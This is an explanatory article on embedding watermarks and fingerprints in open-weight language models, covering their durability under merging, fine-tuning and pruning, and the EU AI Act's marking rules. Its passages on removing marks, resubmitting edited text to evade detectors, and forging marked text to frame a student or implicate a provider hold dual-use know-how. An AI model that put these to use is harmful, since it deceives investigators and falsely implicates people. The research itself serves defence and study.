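Here w(p_θ₀) is the original model's prediction with the green boost added. Only θ changes during training. The mixture has to produce the same full boost whether it contains half of the student's weight change (α = 0.5) or all of it (α = 1). Training should therefore favour weight changes whose effect on the text levels off, so that half of the change has nearly the same effect as all of it.

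This worked well for KTH. After a half-and-half SLERP merge with the unmarked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the detection rate at 1% FPR was about 87%, compared with about 2% for ordinary KTH-D. The KGW version also limited the boost to green tokens among the 100 most likely candidates, which lowers perplexity.

The researchers also tested merges that people are more likely to make. In one, a user fine-tunes the marked model separately on German and on mathematics, then merges the two models to get both skills. The table shows detection at 1% FPR for an equal SLERP merge. "Better parent" is the higher of the two fine-tuned models' scores before merging.

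| Text tested | KGW-D, better parent | KGW-D, merged | Merge-adversarial, better parent | Merge-adversarial, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 47.0% |
| German | 41.4% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| Mathematics | 25.0% | 8.3% | 28.5% | 53.0% |

With merge-adversarial training, the watermark was easier to detect in the merged model than in either parent. A likely reason is that both parents descend from the same marked model. Averaging them keeps the weight change they share, which carries the watermark, and halves the changes from each parent's own fine-tuning. The same arithmetic applies to KGW-D, but its watermark doesn't work well at partial strength.

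The parents' scores also show that the method barely helps against fine-tuning alone. In eight of the nine combinations of fine-tuning data and test text, they were between 2 points lower and 6 points higher than KGW-D's. In the ninth, German text after French fine-tuning, detection was 54%, compared with 42% for KGW-D.

Before modification, the two kinds of marked model were about equally detectable and scored about the same on benchmarks. After French fine-tuning, however, the merge-adversarial model scored 54.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the KGW-D model scored 60.9%. Training the merge-adversarial model took about six hours on eight graphics processors, compared with four hours on four for KGW-D, so it used about three times as much processor time.

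The gain was smaller on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, where detection after a 50/50 merge with the unmarked model rose from 27% to 45%. The researchers reused the Llama settings for Qwen without retuning them. They didn't test models larger than 8 billion parameters, chains of more than three merges, or more aggressive merging formulas such as DARE-TIES, which discards some weight changes and rescales the rest. They also didn't adapt the method to GaussMark.

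### When the unmarked model is a fair worst case

To test whether OpenMark survives merging, Xue and colleagues merged the marked model only with its own unmarked base. For SLERP and plain averaging, this is usually a fair worst case, because it was harsher than a realistic merge with the same share of the marked model in 93% of the settings mentioned earlier. For example, if someone averages the marked model with a fine-tuned version, then averages the result with a second fine-tuned version, the marked model makes up a quarter of the final mixture. The matching test merges one quarter marked model with three quarters unmarked base.

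With TIES, merging with the unmarked base is far too lenient a test. Detection of KGW-D was 80% on English and 70% on mathematics after that merge, but only 32% and 6% after a realistic chain of merges. Merge-adversarial training raised the realistic figures to 42% and 35%, still far below the 90% and 88% it reached in the merge with the base. The watermark is the only difference between a marked model and its base, whereas in a realistic merge it competes with changes from fine-tuning for what TIES keeps. A developer therefore has to test how well a watermark survives TIES on fine-tuned models.

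### Starting from a stronger signal

A watermark can also last longer simply because there is more of it to lose. OpenStamp, which Bakshi and colleagues published in August 2026, puts a strong signal directly into the output layer. This layer multiplies the network's internal state h by a matrix U to get the logits. OpenStamp replaces U with U + ΔW, where ΔW is the product of three matrices, GSP:

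1. P transforms the state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together.
2. S uses the transformed state to choose among a fixed set of green lists, one for each cluster of meanings.
3. G adds δ to the logits of the tokens on the chosen list.

The result resembles KGW, except that the list depends on the meaning of the text so far instead of the previous token. Because S is linear, it can't select exactly one list, and several are usually active to some degree. The detector scores a text by comparing its probability under the marked and original models, so the developer has to keep the original private. This score has no known distribution on unmarked text, so the developer must also calibrate the threshold on sample texts.

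On unmodified Llama 2 7B, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, while Unremovable detected about 87% at a similar perplexity. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits made no measurable difference. During 2,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text, OpenStamp's signal weakened but stayed stronger than those of KGW-D, GaussMark and Unremovable. After LoRA training on the Alpaca instructions, OpenStamp was still detectable in every news text but in only 70% of answers to instructions, about the same as Unremovable's 71%.

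Bakshi and colleagues also tried to remove the mark by resetting the output layer and retraining it. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 before the reset. This rules out one crude form of removal, but a user could fine-tune the existing layer instead.

The main experiments don't cover merging, pruning or full fine-tuning. But OpenStamp changes only the output layer, so a plain average with the unmarked model would give U + ½ΔW, the same watermark with δ halved. The number of texts that remain detectable would depend on how far the original δ exceeded what detection requires. The effect of full fine-tuning is harder to predict, because it can change both the output layer and the internal states that select the green lists.

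MarkTune, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, strengthens GaussMark through reinforcement learning. It begins with a small amount of GaussMark noise, too little to harm the text. The model then writes several continuations of each prompt, and the GaussMark detector scores them. Training makes the higher-scoring continuations more likely. The objective is

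average of ψ(y) − λ L_reg,

where ψ(y) is the GaussMark statistic for a generated text y, L_reg is a penalty for poor text and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty measures how badly the model predicts human-written text or, in another version, how far it departs from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning usually penalises departures from the starting model instead. That works badly here, because strengthening the watermark necessarily moves the model away from where it started. When the researchers tried it, MarkTune did no better than GaussMark at the same text quality.

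The new penalty raised detection at 1% FPR from 79% to 96% on Qwen3 4B and from 71% to 98% on Llama 2 7B, with almost no change in perplexity. But the stronger signal was still easy to weaken. Besides the drop to 75% under INT8 quantization mentioned earlier, detection on Qwen3 4B fell to 84% after WANDA pruning of 20% of the weights and to 58% after a half-and-half SLERP merge.

The merging result suggests that MarkTune resists dilution no better than a simple weight change would. Before the merge, the median text scored about 4.7 standard deviations above chance. The 58% detection rate after the merge implies a median of roughly 2.6, just above the 1% threshold of 2.33. The merge therefore removed a little under half of the signal, about as expected from halving the weight change. OpenMark's corresponding detection rate is 28%, but the two rates don't show which method is more durable,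 because the tests used different models and sampling temperatures (0.7 for MarkTune and 1.0 for OpenMark), and both affect how easy a watermark is to detect.

LoRA fine-tuning on OpenWebText gave similar results. MarkTune's detection rate fell no faster than those of GaussMark and KGW-D, and because it started higher, it was still well above them after 1,500 steps. Zhao and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on a GaussMark model with enough noise to reach 97% detection at 1% FPR, but not on a finished MarkTune model. Full fine-tuning on OpenWebText cut GaussMark's detection rate to 89% after 200 steps and 73% after 1,000, while the text's perplexity improved from 5.8 to 5.4.

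## What can a watermark show about where a text or a model came from?

A watermark can help a teacher find out whether an essay came from a certain model or a modified copy of it. It can also help a developer find out whether the model behind another company's chatbot descends from the developer's own release. The developer's question is much easier to answer, because the developer can collect as much text from the chatbot as the test needs.

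### Judging a single text

Suppose an investigator runs a detector over 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 came from modified copies of a watermarked model. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector wrongly flags 450 of the other 9,000. The share of the 1,000 that it detects depends on how the model was modified. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, KGW-D's detection rate was 99% after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ and 22% after 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text.

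| | Quantized copies (TPR 99%) | Fine-tuned copies (TPR 22%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 990 | 220 |
| False flags | 450 | 450 |
| Share of flagged texts that came from the model | 69% | 33% |
| Share of unflagged texts that came from the model | 0.1% | 8.4% |

Before the test, each text has a 10% chance of having come from the model. If users only quantized their copies, a flag raises that chance to 69%, and no flag almost rules the model out. If users fine-tuned their copies, a flag raises the chance to 33%, and no flag lowers it only to 8.4%. An investigator seldom knows what users did to their copies, so a missing flag is poor evidence that a text came from somewhere else.

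A flag is also weaker evidence when fewer of the texts are marked. If only 100 of the 10,000 texts came from the model, a 99% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate would give 99 correct flags and 495 false ones. A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable. If 1,000 of the texts were marked, the detection rates that Xue and colleagues found for KGW-D after a half-and-half merge would give 300 correct and 450 false flags at a 5% false positive rate, and 120 correct and 90 false flags at 1%.

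The same problem affects estimates of how much of a collection a model wrote. If the detector flags a share f of the texts, the share that came from the model is

p = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With fine-tuned copies, the detector flags 670 texts, so p = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.22 − 0.05) = 10%, which is correct. An investigator who assumed the detection rate was still 99% would get 1.8%.

A correct flag doesn't identify the person who generated the text, because every copy of the released model carries the same watermark. The text may also have come from another company's model, which could pick up the watermark by training on enough of the first model's output. This follows from the sampling variant of distillation, in which a student model learns the watermark from watermarked text alone.

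### Quality, robustness, undetectability and security

Besides durability, Gloaguen and colleagues discuss four requirements that researchers had already set for generation-time watermarks, and ask how each applies to open weights.

Perplexity may miss some of the harm a watermark does to a model's quality. Bakshi and colleagues cite evidence that it doesn't reliably predict how a watermark affects task performance, so they tested OpenStamp on three benchmarks of reasoning and reading comprehension. The watermarked Llama 2 7B's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the unmarked model's.

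These watermarks can also survive paraphrasing. Bakshi and colleagues had another language model paraphrase marked texts from Llama 2 7B. At a 1% false positive rate, the detectors found 91% of OpenStamp's texts, 72% of Unremovable's, 60% of KGW-D's and 55% of GaussMark's. Without the matrix that groups passages by meaning, OpenStamp's detection rate fell to 76%. On Mistral 7B, OpenStamp's lead was smaller, at 79% to Unremovable's 72%. The rates would probably be lower for paraphrased output from a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning and paraphrasing each weaken the signal.

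A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell that the model has one. None of the methods guarantees this. Gloaguen and colleagues note that distilled watermarks have the same weaknesses as the schemes they imitate, and researchers have already published methods for detecting those schemes. But a developer who offers a public detector reveals that the watermark exists anyway, so it then matters more whether users can work out the pattern. Bakshi and colleagues consider Unremovable vulnerable to this because it favours the same tokens in every context.

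Security means resistance to forgery, in which someone without the key produces text that the detector flags. A forger can make it look as if a company's hosted model wrote something harmful. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that forgery matters less for open weights, because users who control the model can more easily get around its refusals and have it write harmful marked text directly. Forgery also threatens watermarks that encode a message, such as a customer number, because a forger can impersonate a customer. This risk doesn't apply when a developer releases one fixed model, because its watermark doesn't encode such a message.

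The argument works for damage to the developer's reputation. It also works, though less obviously, for someone who wants to frame a student for using AI. They need a marked version of the student's own essay rather than harmful output, and they can get one by asking the open model to reword the essay. A word-for-word copy would carry little of the mark, because each next token is nearly certain. The forger could also have the open model reword instructions from a more capable model, and the detector would then attribute them to the open model, which couldn't have produced them itself. Neither forgery requires working out the key. So Gloaguen and colleagues are right that forgery without the key adds little to what users can already do, but this is because users can already make false evidence easily.

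A watermark is therefore weak evidence against a provider. A detected watermark suggests that the wording passed through the model or a model derived from it. It doesn't show that the model supplied the ideas. It also doesn't show that the provider's safeguards failed, because the user may have removed them. Using a watermark as evidence against a user requires something else that connects the person to the text, such as server logs or files on their computer.

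### Who can run the detector?

All this assumes the key stays secret. Someone who knows KGW-D's green lists can replace green tokens with red ones until a text passes as unmarked. They can also make a human-written text look marked by changing a few words.

OpenStamp has a second secret, the original output layer. Anyone who had it could subtract it from the published layer to recover the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues therefore say that the method doesn't suit models whose original weights are already public. Whatever the method, a developer has to add the watermark before the first release. The researchers have published marked versions of four popular open models, but these are only demonstrations, since the unmarked originals are available.

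The method also affects who can run the test. A KGW-D detector needs only the key, so a school or newspaper could run its own copy, but each additional copy makes the key more likely to leak. Detection with GaussMark or OpenStamp requires the private original model, so in practice only the developer can run it. Bakshi and colleagues propose that the developer offer detection as an online service.

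Such a service protects the secrets but has drawbacks. People accused because of a flag have to trust the developer's result, and users who want to avoid detection can submit edited versions of a text until one isn't flagged. Limiting queries would slow them down. The developer also has to keep the service running as long as the model remains in use, which could be long after the developer loses interest.

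### Fingerprinting a deployed model

Some developers release weights under licences that forbid commercial use. If a company runs such a model behind a paid service, the developer can't inspect the weights but can send the service questions and check the answers for a fingerprint, a hidden feature that reveals the model's origin.

Earlier fingerprinting methods trained the model to give fixed replies to particular prompts. In Instructional Fingerprinting, eight strings of random characters all trigger the same unusual reply. Scalable Fingerprinting uses 1,024 ordinary questions with unusual answers. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed replies with a watermark that appears only in one domain, such as answers to French prompts.

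They distil KGW into the model on French text, using the usual KL loss, with k = 1, γ = 0.25 and δ = 4. On other text, a second loss keeps the model close to the original:

L_reg = Σ max(p_θ(i) − p_θ₀(i), 0), summed over all tokens i at each position.

Here p_θ is the fingerprinted model's probability and p_θ₀ is the original's. The sum includes only increases in probability, but every increase comes with an equal decrease elsewhere, so the loss is zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities.

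To test a suspect service, the developer sends it 1,000 French prompts and joins the answers, each at most 200 tokens long, into one text. The detector counts green tokens as usual, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers estimate that the test costs about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices.

They fingerprinted Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B and repeated each test five times. The watermark fingerprint succeeded every time in what they count as 25 common deployment scenarios and five attacks aimed specifically at it. The table shows success rates for some of the tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

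| Modification | Instructional | Scalable | French watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 4 bits | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Pruning of 50% (WANDA) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning on Alpaca instructions | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning on French conversations | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Translation of answers into Chinese and back | 100% | 0% | 100% |

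The fingerprint survived even when the service told the model to answer only in English. The answers were mostly in English, but the French prompts still triggered a weaker form of the watermark.

These results are consistent with the poor durability of ordinary watermarks, because the developer can add up many weak signals. The median text from the fine-tuned KGW-D model, which had a 22% detection rate, scores about 0.87 standard deviations above chance, below the 1.64 needed for detection. If n texts of equal length come from the same model, the expected score of the combined text is √n times as high. Thirteen texts would bring it to 3.1, roughly the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate, and 100 texts to 8.7. Gloaguen and colleagues could detect the fingerprint in Llama 3.1 8B with 100 queries, even after full fine-tuning on French conversations. The developer can also choose prompts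 with many plausible answers, whereas an investigator with a single essay has no control over its prompt.

Limiting the watermark to one domain also made it more durable. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 3B either a French-only watermark or one covering all text, fine-tuned both versions on other material, and then tested them with French prompts. The French-only version kept a stronger signal. The researchers call this surprising, but it probably happened because the French-only model already predicts unmarked text outside French, so fine-tuning on such text does little to remove the watermark.

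The fingerprint mainly worsens the model for French speakers. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge, scored Llama 3.1 8B's French answers at 6.9 out of 10 without the fingerprint and 4.8 with it. That is a substantial drop, although accuracy on a set of French benchmarks fell by only one percentage point. A weaker watermark may be enough for detection, since 1,000 queries to Qwen 2.5 3B revealed the fingerprint at every strength tested, from δ = 0.5 to δ = 4.

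The scenarios leave out merging, one of the two modifications that did the most damage in the 2025 watermark tests. The method also relies on keeping the domain secret. A company that knew the domain was French could refuse all French prompts, though it would lose its French-speaking customers.

A successful test doesn't prove who owns a model, because someone could add their own fingerprint to a downloaded model and then claim to have made it. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore expect ownership claims to need other evidence, such as training records or electricity bills. They also point out that no precedent yet shows whether courts would enforce these licences.

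### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The requirement took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

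The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that general-purpose models fall outside Article 50, but a system built on one, such as a chatbot, can fall within it. Reed Smith, another law firm, reports that the final guidelines distinguish open-source systems, which remain subject to Article 50, from open-source components such as models. A developer that only uploads weights therefore seems to have no duty to watermark them.

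The marking duty applies instead to companies that build products with the model. They control how their products sample text, so they can use an ordinary generation-time watermark. A weight-embedded watermark would matter most when people run the bare model themselves, but the duty doesn't seem to apply there.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a company as the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing generative system, for example with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name.

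The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in final form on 10 June 2026, explains in more detail how providers can comply. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in plain text of more than 200 tokens, the length used in most of the tests described above. Text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or Word document, generally needs digitally signed metadata as well.

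The Code only encourages model developers to build in watermarking that companies using their models can easily apply. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft went further by suggesting that open-weight models carry marks encoded in the weights during training, but the final rules for providers don't include this. The only provision in those rules specific to open-source licences lets signatories who use them simply advise in their documentation against removing metadata, while other signatories must prohibit users from removing it.

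A company may rely on a watermark built in by the model's developer, but it remains responsible for the result and must make sure the marking has been tested before launch. If the company's own fine-tuning has erased the watermark, the company needs another one. The Code's list of common alterations that a watermark should withstand includes paraphrasing and translation but not changes to the weights. The Code also calls for low error rates but doesn't set a figure.

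Signatories must offer a free detector, as a public specification, software or an online service. Because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks, signatories may limit access to text detectors to verified experts, including regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools. This would reduce careless accusations, but a student whose work was flagged by a school might be unable to check the result. If a provider stops offering a detector it developed and doesn't replace it, it must give the detector to the authorities. This would help with open-weight models that outlast their developers.

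The European Commission lists Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Google, Meta and Mistral among the signatories of the provider section. All five have released open-weight models. Signing commits them to marking the output of their systems in the EU, but not to putting a text watermark in the weights they release. Gloaguen and colleagues consider such watermarks not yet ready for deployment.
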